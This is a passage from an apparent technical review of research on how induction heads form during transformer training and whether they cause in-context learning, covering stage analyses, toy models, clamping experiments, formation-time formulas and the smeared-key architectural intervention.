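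Attention also reorganized substantially well after induction heads formed. In OLMo 1B, one of the three models, induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but the share of heads acting as attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu mainly measured the copying of random tokens, so we don't know whether the in-context learning score stayed flat through these changes. Even so, the changes make it hard to infer from a constant score that the mechanism stayed the same. This is a much bigger problem for claims about fully trained models than for claims about the phase change itself.

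### The order of development in a two-layer model

Researchers can follow training more closely in small models because it is practical to save them often. Hoogland and colleagues saved theirs every 10 steps and estimated how freely the weights could vary without raising the loss. They placed stage boundaries where this estimate leveled off, and looked for changes in the model's behavior and attention during each stage.

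| Steps | Billions of tokens | What develops |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | 0–0.09 | Bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | 0.09–0.67 | Use of position, and common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | 0.67–0.87 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.74 | Induction heads, with the jump in in-context learning |
| 17,000–50,000 | 1.74–5.12 | No significant change on the study's measures |

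By step 900, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible from the current token alone. Removing positional information had almost no effect on the loss before then, but it did afterwards. To check that the model was learning particular phrases and not just using more context in general, the researchers compared its loss on the last token of 1,000 common phrases with its loss at the same position in ordinary text. The loss on the phrases fell much faster.

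The boundaries between stages are not as clean as a table makes them look. Some first-layer heads began attending to the previous token before step 6,500, and the two that ended up in the induction circuit kept strengthening while the induction heads formed. (The appendix also describes the prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier copy of the current token, when an induction head should attend to the token after it. This may be only a slip in the description, since the heads in question do compose with previous-token heads.)

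Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model. It mastered bigrams, began to use position and started to improve on common phrases at the same step 900, so these early developments don't need a second layer. Its loss curve also had a noticeable bump, so the bump that Olsson and colleagues took as a sign of the phase change can evidently appear without induction heads.

To track when the heads of the induction circuit began to compose, the researchers used a score from Elhage and colleagues' earlier work:

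$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK} W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

Here $W_{OV}$ combines the earlier head's value and output matrices and determines what that head writes, while $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines what the later head matches. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the later head's keys read from the same directions the earlier head writes to. *Embryology of a Language Model* reports that this score climbed gradually from about step 2,000 and changed slope around step 8,500, when prefix matching and in-context learning began their main rise.

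This fits poorly with the simplest version of the shared-cause account. If learning to compose were enough to enable many uses of context at once, in-context learning should have started to improve noticeably thousands of steps earlier. But the score measures only how the weights line up, and a weak connection between two heads may have no useful effect.

A gradual build-up is also compatible with a sudden jump in behavior. An induction circuit needs a previous-token head that attends to the right place, an induction head that uses the first head's output, and an output that makes the right token more likely. If the strengths of these parts roughly multiply, a circuit with each part at half strength has only $(1/2)^3$, or one eighth, of its full effect. Steady improvement in the parts would then make the circuit's effect appear to rise abruptly, with no separate event to trigger it.

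### Other structures that develop at the same time

The shared-cause account requires other mechanisms to form alongside induction heads, and at least one does in this small model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studied the 11 of the model's 16 heads that are not induction heads and do not attend mainly to the current or previous token. These heads mostly predict multigrams, which are common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps. At first, the two layers' heads appear to learn multigrams separately. While the induction heads are forming, the composition scores between the two layers' multigram heads start to rise, and the second-layer heads learn harder sequences.

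One second-layer head specializes in closing brackets. When the researchers replaced its output with its average output, the loss on sentences with parentheses rose sharply. They then left the head intact and disturbed only what it received from the first-layer multigram heads. By the end of training, this hurt its predictions for nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones. This dependence on the first layer arose around when the composition scores started to rise.

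This finding weakens one argument in the original paper. Olsson and colleagues saw no real alternative to induction heads as the source of in-context learning in two-layer attention-only models. The only other candidate they considered was simple copying heads, which one-layer models also have. Like induction heads, the multigram circuit needs two layers, and it develops during the same period.

*Embryology of a Language Model* found a second structure. For each head and each predicted token, the paper estimated whether small changes to the head that hurt the model overall would also make that token less likely, which would suggest that the head helps to predict it. This gave every token 16 numbers, one per head, and the paper plotted tokens with similar numbers close together. At step 9,000, tokens that complete a repeated pair were still mixed in with the rest. By step 17,500 they had separated,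 as expected if the induction circuit had formed in between.

Spaces and line breaks also separated from other tokens, starting earlier, at about step 1,000. By step 9,000, those that follow other spaces had formed their own cluster. At the end of training, their positions in the plot reflected how many spaces came before them. The model seems to have learned to count spaces, although Wang and colleagues could not identify the mechanism. Their tokenizer has only 5,000 tokens and often gives a space its own token, which probably makes this structure more prominent than it would be with other tokenizers.

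Neither structure is likely to explain much of the jump in the in-context learning score. An opening bracket or a run of spaces usually lies within a few dozen tokens of the prediction that depends on it. A model that learns to use such nearby text should improve about as much at token 50 as at token 500, so the improvement should cancel when one loss is subtracted from the other. Repeated names and phrases are different because earlier copies accumulate as the text goes on. Neither study measured how much these structures contribute to the score. But the shared-cause account can explain most of the jump only if other mechanisms also draw on distant text, and these studies found none besides induction heads.

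### Whether the order favors any account

Under all four explanations, induction heads form after previous-token heads because they need those heads' output, so this order doesn't help distinguish the explanations. The model also learned bigrams and phrases before it learned to use longer context, but that doesn't distinguish them either, because simple predictions seem to come before contextual ones even where induction heads would be useless. Hoogland and colleagues saw a similar progression in a second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, that they trained on linear regression. Each prompt gave up to eight examples of four input numbers and one output, with a new rule for every prompt, so the model could not get the next output by copying an earlier one. By about step 1,000 it had learned to guess zero every time, which is the best answer without context, and it learned to use the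 examples only after that.

The timing of composition is more informative because in-context learning improved mainly with prefix matching, long after composition began. This favors induction heads over a general ability to compose as the direct source of the improvement, at least in this model. Wang and colleagues found that in-context learning develops at different times in the two induction heads, which allows a more demanding check. If the heads directly produce the gain, the in-context learning score should rise in two steps that match those times.

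Hoogland and colleagues found nothing significant after step 17,000 in this model, so it provides no support for the prerequisite account. But a two-layer model without MLPs has little room for a later mechanism to take over. *Embryology of a Language Model* studied the same small architecture, so we can't generalize its results to larger models either.

The order also doesn't show whether the score mostly measures copying. Hoogland and colleagues used the same difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, and their example of improvement was again predicting "Dursley" after the name's first appearance in the Harry Potter passage. A model that had learned only to copy would have produced much the same curves.

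## What determines when induction heads form

Induction heads form abruptly, although training changes the weights in small steps, and they form at different points in different training setups. Both facts affect how much researchers can conclude from induction heads and in-context learning developing at the same time. If researchers know what determines when the heads form, they can change that timing and check whether the timing of in-context learning changes too.

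### Why a circuit with several parts forms suddenly

If the strengths of a circuit's parts multiply, steady improvement in each part is enough to make the whole appear abruptly. The parts also hold back each other's growth, as a toy case with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, shows. Suppose a circuit needs both of its parts, so that its output is $ab$, and the correct output is 1. The loss is then $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each number in proportion to how much the change would lower the loss:

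$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab).$$

The growth of $a$ depends on $b$. While $b$ is close to zero, a better $a$ makes almost no difference to the output, so training hardly improves it, and the same holds for $b$. If both start at the same small value, the output $p = ab$ obeys

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p),$$

which is the equation for the early spread and later saturation of an epidemic. From a start of $a = b = 0.01$, the output takes 3.5 units of time to climb from 0.0001 to 0.1, and only another 2.2 to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. If $b$ instead stays at 1 throughout, then $da/dt = 1 - a$. The output improves fastest at the very beginning and reaches 0.9 after 2.3 units, with no plateau.

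The starting values change the wait but not the rise. If $a = b = 0.001$ at the start, the output takes 5.8 units to reach 0.1 and still takes 2.2 more to reach 0.9. Adding a third factor lengthens the wait far more. If the output is $abc$ and all three numbers start at 0.01, the wait is about 98 units, while the rise takes about 2.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) analyzed a version of this three-factor case with vectors instead of single numbers. They proved that the point where all the factors are zero is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ from this point changes the loss by only about $\varepsilon^3$, compared with $\varepsilon^2$ for two factors, so training takes longer to move away from it.

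In the toy case, $a$ and $b$ rise sharply at the same moment, although each would have grown smoothly if the other had already been in place. So when several measurements of one circuit jump together, we should count them as one event rather than several coincidences.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

To see whether real induction heads develop this way, Singh and colleagues trained small transformers, with two attention-only layers of eight heads each, on a matching task. Each sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give that character's label. There were 50 characters and five labels, paired at random in every sequence so that the model couldn't memorize which label went with which character.

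Accuracy first stalled at about 50% because the model had learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence. Guessing among all five labels would have given 20%. Then the loss dropped suddenly as second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The model also did well on characters and pairs of labels that it hadn't seen in training.

The researchers then repeated the training using a method they call clamping, in which they replaced chosen activations with ideal values throughout training and let the model learn everything else. For example, they could force a second-layer head to attend only to the correct label, so the model had to learn only the copying. If the remaining part had interacting pieces of its own, the loss curve would show a plateau instead of falling smoothly.

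| What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a sudden drop |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Almost the same |
| The whole job of the previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sudden drop, over 60% shorter |
| The second-layer head's attention to the correct label | Copying | Smooth |
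| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact to produce the phase change: a first layer that passes on the previous token, a match between query and key, and a step that copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers mostly focused on the first two and assumed copying was easy.

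Clamping also revealed a weakness in the usual way of studying training. The researchers took snapshots from an ordinary run, gave each one a perfect attention pattern, and measured how well it copied. By this measure, copying seemed to develop abruptly, even though the model had learned it smoothly in the clamped run. In an ordinary run, one part of the circuit can look abrupt because its growth depends on the other parts. An abrupt prefix-matching curve like those of Olsson and colleagues therefore doesn't show that matching set off the change.

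The timing of the phase change depended on the data. When the model had more characters to tell apart, it took longer to learn to match but no longer to learn to copy. When there were more labels, it took much longer to learn to copy, but not to match. Either change delayed the formation of the whole circuit, although the effect of adding labels varied somewhat between random starting points. Spare capacity also affected the timing, as a network with only one working second-layer head still learned the task, but later than a network with all eight.

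These results make it unlikely that two circuits with nothing in common would finish forming at the same time, since each would have its own delay. But circuits that share a slow part, such as the same first-layer heads, could easily finish together. The explanation of abruptness therefore fits the shared-cause account and the direct account equally well.

### What the model learns first

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, had already traced the jump to a series of steps, each dependent on the one before. In Reddy's task, a two-layer network received eight items, each followed by one of 32 labels, and then had to label a ninth item of the same class as one of the eight. Accuracy rose slowly at first as the network learned to pick one of the labels in the sequence, but not which one was correct. It then jumped exactly when the first layer began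 attending to the previous token and the second layer to the correct label.

Reddy reproduced the jump in a stripped-down model whose attention layers had only two adjustable numbers. One, $\beta$, sets how strongly each token attends to the one before it, and the other, $\alpha$, sets how strongly the final item attends to a label whose preceding item matches. A simplified formula for $N$ pairs shows how the second layer depends on the first:

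$$y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N}, \qquad \text{attention to the correct label} = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}.$$

With eight pairs and $\alpha = 9$, an untrained first layer ($\beta = 0$) gives $y = 1$, and the correct label gets about 15% of the attention. If the first layer attends perfectly, $y$ is close to 9 and the same second layer gives the correct label 99.8% of the attention. A third number, in the output stage, depends in turn on this attention. Because the formula contains exponentials, the loss falls even more steeply than in the toy case.

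Reddy removed the slow phase by using only eight labels and putting all eight in every sequence, so that guessing among the labels present was no better than guessing at random. Only two of six runs then learned to use the context, and the other four settled on a worse solution. Normally, learning to guess among the labels present apparently trains the output stage, which then gives the attention layers something to improve. Reddy cautions that larger models may use other mechanisms, and that common training shortcuts could make the slow phase unnecessary.

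*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a similar order mathematically. Its transformer has one head per layer and starts with every weight at zero, and its data have no preferred direction. Training therefore favors no direction either, so each block of weights can only become a multiple of a few fixed patterns. The paper reduces training to 19 of these multiples, which it calls pseudo-parameters. Three of them make up the induction head and control attention to the previous item, matching and output.

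Muşat and colleagues proved that when only these three can change, and under some further simplifications, output always develops first, then matching, and then attention to the previous item. Before training, attention averages everything in the context. That average includes the correct label, so the model gains a little by outputting it. The gain shrinks as the number of pairs $N$ grows, and the output stage takes time proportional to $N$ to develop. Matching then learns from an even weaker signal, so the complete head takes time proportional to $N^2$ to form.

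This proof is about when the head forms. It can't show that the head causes in-context learning, because it defines in-context learning as arriving when all three quantities have passed a threshold. The evidence for a causal link comes from the paper's training runs, in which the loss fell even when only those three quantities could change.

The parts of the circuit also form in a different order on real text. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed, previous-token heads strengthened before induction heads formed, whereas in the proof, attention to the previous item develops last. This is probably because knowing the previous token helps a language model predict common phrases, and the synthetic task contains no phrases. A language model can therefore learn one part of the circuit because it helps with another prediction, so the order and delay in synthetic tasks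 don't reliably predict those in language models.

### Predicting the date in language models

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a rule that holds for language models. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the number of excerpts per update (the batch size, $B$) and the number of tokens per excerpt (the context size, $C$). They also included six published models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the date of formation. The number of updates before that bend was approximately

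$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

For a batch of 16 excerpts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For the published models, which used 1,024 excerpts of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Model size had no detectable effect on when they form.

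Across 35 models, the predicted and observed formation times had a correlation of 0.986 when measured in tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the researchers converted updates into tokens by multiplying both times by $BC$, which varied by a factor of about 4,000 between models. The two would therefore correlate strongly even if the formula were mediocre. In a fairer test, they fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. The formula still did well, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variation over five such splits.

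The formula doesn't hold in every setup. Hoogland and colleagues used 100 excerpts of 1,024 tokens per update, for which it predicts formation at about step 1,400. Their second-layer heads began to match prefixes at about step 8,500, six times as late. The formula doesn't account for the tokenizer or the presence of MLPs, which differed between the two studies.

Aoyama and colleagues selected excerpts to vary the share that contained at least one repeated pair of tokens, while keeping batch and context size the same. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose faster once it started to rise, but the point in training when the rise began did not change significantly. The correlation between repetition and that starting point was −0.64, which is not small, so a larger experiment might find an effect. When only 30% of the excerpts contained a repeat, no induction heads formed.

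Another experiment used artificial text to separate how often a token reappears from how reliably the same token follows it again. Reliability mattered more, evidently because copying has to be right often enough when a token reappears. In two texts with the same number of repeated pairs, induction heads formed when repeated tokens were rare but 90% of them had the same successor as before. They did not form when repeated tokens were nine times as common but only 10% had the same successor.

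In Aoyama and colleagues' formula, induction heads form after fewer updates when the training excerpts are longer, but Muşat and colleagues proved that longer contexts delay them. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), which studied recall of paired items, also found a delay, according to Aoyama and colleagues. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the model is graded on one answer per sequence, so a longer sequence adds distractors but no more graded answers to learn from. A language model is graded on its prediction at every position, and longer excerpts also contain more repeats to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of searching a long context eventually outweighs these benefits, in which case their formula would fail for very long excerpts.

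Aoyama and colleagues measured induction but not the in-context learning score. They compared the models' final losses on ordinary text, but in chunks of 64 tokens, which are too short for the score because it uses the loss at the 500th token. The study shows that researchers can change when induction heads form. A co-perturbation test would also check whether the gain in in-context learning shifts by the same amount.

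Measuring the loss at tokens 50 and 500 in the longer-context runs would show whether the timing of in-context learning shifted too. But varying batch size would still not isolate the effect of induction heads, because it also changes when attention starts to follow grammatical structure, the other development that *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) used to define the phase change. If in-context learning also shifted, the shared-cause account could explain that as well.

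### When the model has another way to solve the task

Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels in their task, and Muşat and colleagues used random labels, so a model could solve either task only by looking in the context. In both cases, there was no serious alternative to the direct account.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied what happens when a model can solve a task either by looking up the answer in its context or by memorizing labels. They again used handwritten characters, but with 12,800 classes, each with a permanent label. Every sequence included a labeled example of the class the model had to identify, so either strategy could work. To tell which one the model was using, the researchers tested it on sequences with changed labels.

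The model first learned to look up the answer by finding the matching character in the sequence and using the label next to it. A mixed strategy later replaced this one. The model remembered a character's label from training but chose only among the labels in the sequence. During this switch, the first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The second-layer heads' weights barely changed, but these heads then found the remembered label instead of the one next to the matching character, so they were no longer induction heads by a behavioral definition.

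The two strategies also helped each other. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that only looking up would work, the model got stuck on a long plateau. When they gave it the second layer and output weights from the end of the earlier run, it learned to look up answers quickly. The same kinds of weights from a model trained on sequences that never rewarded looking up also helped, so parts that had developed for one use of the context made another use easier to learn. These weights helped only if they came from the middle of that model's training.

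This is a working example of the sharing that the shared-cause account requires. It shows that two uses of context can depend on the same heads even in a network with two attention-only layers, though it doesn't show that language models share parts in this way. It also shows that when lookup appears in training can depend on how far a competing strategy has developed, which an experiment with only one possible solution could not reveal.

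The controlled cases only partly support the direct account for natural language. They show that an induction head can produce a sudden gain in in-context learning by itself, which strengthens the weak claim that the heads contribute some of the gain. They offer little support for the strong claim that the heads contribute most of it, because in tasks with only one solution the head's share of the gain is close to 100% by design. In ordinary text, a model can also improve its predictions by recognizing a document's topic, style and format, and these experiments don't measure how much of the gain comes from this.

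## Changing the attention keys so that one layer can form induction heads

To test on ordinary text whether induction heads cause the gain, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily. They trained changed and unchanged models and compared when the in-context learning score rose in each. This is co-perturbation evidence because they altered whether and when the heads could form and checked whether the score changed to match.

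Deleting heads after training can't replace this test. As Barez and colleagues point out, deleting an induction head from a finished model shows that the model depends on the head at that point, but not that it gained the ability to learn in context because the head formed.

### Blending each key with the previous one

Smeared keys give a first-layer head the previous-token information it lacks by mixing in the key from one position back:

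$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key the head would ordinarily compute at position $j$, and $k_{j-1}$ is the key at the previous position. Each head has its own $\alpha$, a single number that training adjusts along with the weights. The function $\sigma(\alpha) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1, the share given to $k_j$. If the share is close to 1, the head behaves like an ordinary one. If it is close to 0, every position uses the previous position's key. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays the same.

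Queries and values also stay the same, and the method works because the values aren't shifted. With a fully shifted key, the "leys" in "The Dursleys" has the key for "urs", so a head that searches for "urs" attends to "leys" and retrieves the value for "leys". *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes a later design that mixes neighboring values as well as keys. Smeared keys do the previous-token head's job with only one added parameter per head, or 12 per layer in these models, so extra capacity can't explain a large effect.

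The change also falls outside the assumptions of Sanford and colleagues' proof about one-layer transformers. The proof relies on Alice being able to summarize her tokens without knowing where Bob's question mark is. With smeared keys, the key at each of Alice's bits depends partly on the token before it, which belongs to Bob, so Alice can no longer write the summary. *Phase Space Attention* (Maitra, Sood and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a related change they developed at Qualcomm, which falls outside the bound's assumptions rather than beating the bound.

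### What the head still has to learn

Consider a text with ten positions. Token A is at position 4, B follows it at position 5, and A appears again at position 10, where the model must now predict what comes next. Suppose that the query for A scores 8 against the key for A and 0 against every other key. In an ordinary layer, B's share of the attention is

$$\frac{1}{2e^{8}+8} \approx 0.0002.$$

The head divides nearly all its attention between the two A's, one of which is the current position itself.

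Now let $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.2$. The new key at B is 80% the key for A, so B scores $0.8 \times 8 = 6.4$. Each A keeps only 20% of its own key and scores 1.6. B's share becomes

$$\frac{e^{6.4}}{e^{6.4}+2e^{1.6}+7} \approx 0.97.$$

With an even blend, $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.5$, B and both A's score 4, so B receives only about 0.32 of the attention, the same as each A.

More generally, if a match scores $s$, B's score exceeds each A's by $(1-2\sigma(\alpha))\,s$. The table shows B's share for several blends at match scores of 8 and 16.

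| $\sigma(\alpha)$ | B's share if a match scores 8 | B's share if a match scores 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary keys) | 0.0002 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | over 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.997 | over 0.999 |

Below one half, a stronger match directs more attention to B. At one half, B gets at most a third of the attention, however strong the match, and above one half a strong match reduces B's share. Smeared keys therefore make induction possible in one layer, but training still has to move $\alpha$ in the right direction, learn queries and keys that match, and learn to copy.

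So we should still expect a phase change, but sooner, as in Singh and colleagues' synthetic task when they supplied the previous-token head's entire function.

### Predictions and results

Olsson and colleagues firmly predicted that one-layer models with smeared keys would go through the phase change if induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. They said only that the phase change "perhaps might happen earlier" in deeper models. The one-layer models are the more serious test, because unchanged timing in deeper models would not have counted against their hypothesis.

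If induction heads are only one of several major sources of in-context learning, the gain in deeper models should come in two steps. Suppose, hypothetically, that an ordinary two-layer model's in-context learning score rises by 0.3 nats at 2 billion tokens, and that induction heads supply 0.2 of this. If smeared keys make the heads form at 1 billion tokens instead and affect nothing else, the score should rise by 0.2 nats at 1 billion tokens and by another 0.1 at 2 billion.

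Olsson and colleagues compared each smeared-key model with an ordinary control of the same size, trained in the same way. Of the two one-layer models, only the one with smeared keys went through the phase change. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its control. The researchers report that induction heads and in-context learning changed together in both cases, and say this is consistent with their predictions.

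The paired models received the same text in the same order, with the same learning-rate warm-up. If the schedule or some run of documents had determined when the phase change happened, both two-layer models would have changed at the same time. They did not, so the comparison rules out this explanation, which the timing evidence alone could not do.

Olsson and colleagues report in their main text that in-context learning forms earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but their model details state that they present smeared-key models with only one and two layers. Barez and colleagues repeat the broader claim in their survey, writing that the transition comes earlier "in deeper models". Olsson and colleagues' evidence supports this claim only for two-layer models.

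The claim about timing therefore depends on a single pair of two-layer models, each trained once. Different starting weights could explain a difference between two runs, but that seems unlikely if the shift was clear, because Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed at nearly the same point whatever the starting weights. A more serious gap is that two smeared-key models can't cover both depths with and without MLPs, so the conclusion is an extrapolation for at least some kinds of small model.

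The paper plots its results as curves but doesn't state in the text how much earlier the two-layer phase change comes or how large the one-layer gain is. The claim in the paper's heading that in-context learning shifts "in a precisely matching way" is therefore a judgment about the shape of the curves. The size of the one-layer gain matters for the strong claim. If the score rises to the usual 0.4 nats, a single layer of induction heads can produce a gain as large as a deep model's, but if it stops well short of that, something else in deeper models must supply the rest.

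### A sufficient mechanism

A one-layer model has no layers to compose, yet it still makes the jump in in-context learning once its keys contain information about the previous token. This result is most useful as evidence against the idea that in-context learning improves because a model learns to compose its layers. Composition therefore matters for the jump at least partly because it provides this information, and a model that gets the information another way doesn't need composition.

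This doesn't refute the shared-cause account for ordinary deep models, where other composed heads could still supply part of the gain. The one-layer model shows what happens when most of those heads can't exist, but not how much they contribute in deeper models.

Olsson and colleagues limit their conclusion in much the same way. They conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, but add that this mechanism may not fully explain in-context learning in larger models. A minimal mechanism is enough to produce the effect, but it need not be the only way to do so, or account for most of the effect in a model with 40 layers. The experiment concerns how the gain first arises, so it also leaves open whether the mechanism changes later in training.

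"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates this evidence "medium, interventional" for small models, with or without MLPs, and "weak, interventional" for large models. The ratings are the same for the claims that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. For small attention-only models, medium seems fair, or even cautious, for the first claim. It is harder to justify for the second without a figure for how much the change improved in-context learning in one-layer models. There is even less evidence for models with MLPs. For large models, a test on models with at most two layers can't support much more than a weak rating.

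### Does the change act only through induction heads?

In statistics, an instrument is something that changes a suspected cause so that researchers can measure its effect. It is valid only if it affects the outcome through that cause alone. For example, researchers might test whether exercise improves sleep by giving half of a group free gym memberships. If the gym also has a sauna, and saunas help people sleep, then better sleep among the members doesn't show that exercise was responsible.

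Smeared keys have a similar problem. They give every head information about the previous token, whether or not the head performs induction. If other mechanisms can also use this information, part of the gain may come from them.

In a one-layer model we can work out what these other mechanisms would be. Let $s(a,b)$ be the score that a head's query for token $a$ gives to its ordinary key for token $b$, leaving aside position. Write $t_i$ for the current token and $t_j$ for the token at position $j$. With smeared keys, the score for position $j$ is

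$$\sigma(\alpha)\,s(t_i,t_j) + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,s(t_i,t_{j-1}).$$

The same function $s$ appears twice, so smearing lets the head apply a relation it could already learn and then attend one position further on. It doesn't let the head learn a new kind of relation between two tokens. If the relation links identical tokens and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is small, the head is an induction head.

But the relation can also link different tokens. After "Mrs", for example, a head might attend to whatever followed "Mr" and predict "Dursley" from the husband's name. This rule uses distant text and would raise the in-context learning score, but a head that had learned it only for titles wouldn't match prefixes on random tokens. It could be called a looser form of induction or a rival to it, depending partly on how induction is defined.

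A head with a more even blend can also attend to particular pairs of tokens, because its score is highest where both $t_{j-1}$ and $t_j$ match its query. It could distinguish "New York" from "York" alone, which an ordinary first-layer head can't do. This might help heads that predict common phrases. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found such heads developing alongside induction heads in a two-layer model.

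A second layer makes more possible, including matching on several tokens in a row. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes how an ordinary two-layer transformer can match on the last $k$ tokens. The first layer uses $k$ heads, each copying the token from a fixed distance back. A second-layer head then compares the last $k$ tokens of the text with the $k$ tokens before each candidate. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gives a construction that needs only two first-layer heads however large $k$ is, so a model with 12 heads per layer has more than enough.

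Smeared keys reduce the copying needed for such matching. To match on two tokens by the first method, an ordinary model must copy from both one and two positions back. With fully smeared keys in the second layer, one previous-token head is enough. With that head, each position holds a record of its own token and the one before. Smearing then shifts this record one position later, so the key at a candidate position describes the two tokens before it.

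A head that matches on two tokens still counts as an induction head under Olsson and colleagues' definition, which allows a match on "the current and/or recent tokens". The two-layer result could therefore support their thesis even if longer matches produced much of the early gain. In that case, it would be weaker evidence about the simple one-token rule, which Redwood Research found in its replication to be only part of what induction heads do.

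These side routes also weaken the test of whether in-context learning has several major sources. If it does, we would expect only part of the gain to come early, but this assumes that the other sources still appear at their usual point in training. If they also rely on previous-token information, smeared keys may make them appear earlier along with the induction heads, and the whole gain will come early in a single jump. We would then see the same curve whether induction heads caused almost all of in-context learning or were only one of several major sources.

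The problem is less serious for the one-layer model. Its heads can use the extra information in only a few ways. The simplest is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, which works for any token in the vocabulary. Induction is therefore probably the main source of that model's gain. In the two-layer model, faster induction is a good explanation for the earlier timing, but there are more alternative explanations.

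### A synthetic test with better controls

Maitra and colleagues ran some of the controls that the smeared-key experiment lacked, although on artificial sequences. Their change subtracts the previous key where smeared keys add it:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = k_j + \gamma\,(k_j - k_{j-1}),$$

where the researchers fix $\gamma$ before training. The subtraction doesn't prevent induction. If the query learns to point the opposite way, the token after a match gets a high score and the match itself gets a low one, which removes the competition from the A's in the ten-position example.

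They trained one-layer models on a recall task with 14 pairs, where guessing succeeds 7.1% of the time. They applied the change to the keys, the queries or both, and compared it with other blends of neighboring vectors. Each accuracy is an average over three training runs at the best setting tried.

| Change to the one-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| Previous vector subtracted from queries only | 3.3% |
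| Previous vector subtracted from keys only | 94.9% |
| Previous vector subtracted from both, equally | 81.1% |
| Smoothing, which adds the previous vector | 42.8% |
| Weights for the previous vector learned in training | 100% |

The query-only version serves as a control. It uses the same formula and also gives heads information about a previous token, but in a place where a single layer can't use it for induction. Its failure shows that extra local information isn't enough on this task and that the information has to be in the keys. Both this version and the unchanged model do worse than guessing. Maitra and colleagues explain that such a head can single out only the match itself, which is one place before the answer. The ordinary head in the ten-position example makes the same mistake.

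When the weights were learned freely, the queries stayed almost unchanged. In the keys, the previous vector got a weight of −1.04 relative to the current one, so each key was close to the difference between the current and previous vectors. Smeared keys can't do this because both of their weights are positive. The smoothing version is the most similar one in the table to smeared keys, and its lower accuracy suggests that adding neighboring keys is a comparatively poor way to enable induction. The comparison is inexact because a smeared-key model can learn its blend, while the smoothing version's blend was fixed.

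Only something like induction can solve this task, so the placebo tests how the architectural change enables induction, but not whether previous-token information helps in other ways on ordinary text.

In a second experiment, Maitra and colleagues tested which route a deeper model takes when it could perform induction either within one layer or by composing two. They trained 192 small models with 2 to 16 layers on sequences in which a passage of 24 to 48 random tokens repeats. This time they applied the change to both queries and keys in every layer, with eight values of $\gamma$ that included zero. When $\gamma$ was at least 0.5, a linear readout of the residual stream after the first attention layer predicted the next token with 76% accuracy on average, compared with 0.9%, barely above chance, without the change.

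The researchers then switched the change off in parts of the trained models. In models with up to eight layers and $\gamma$ of at least 0.5, switching it off in the first layer alone lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points, and switching it off in every layer lowered it by 88. Switching it off in the last layer lowered accuracy by less than one point. Some of the loss may come from later layers receiving inputs unlike those in training. At 16 layers, the first layer accounted for 81 of the 90 points lost, so the deepest models relied partly on the change in later layers.

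So models with many layers still came to depend on induction heads that form within a single layer. The two-layer smeared-key model may have done the same. If it did, its early phase change came from induction heads in the first layer, without composition, and we can infer little from the result about how quickly an ordinary model learns to compose.

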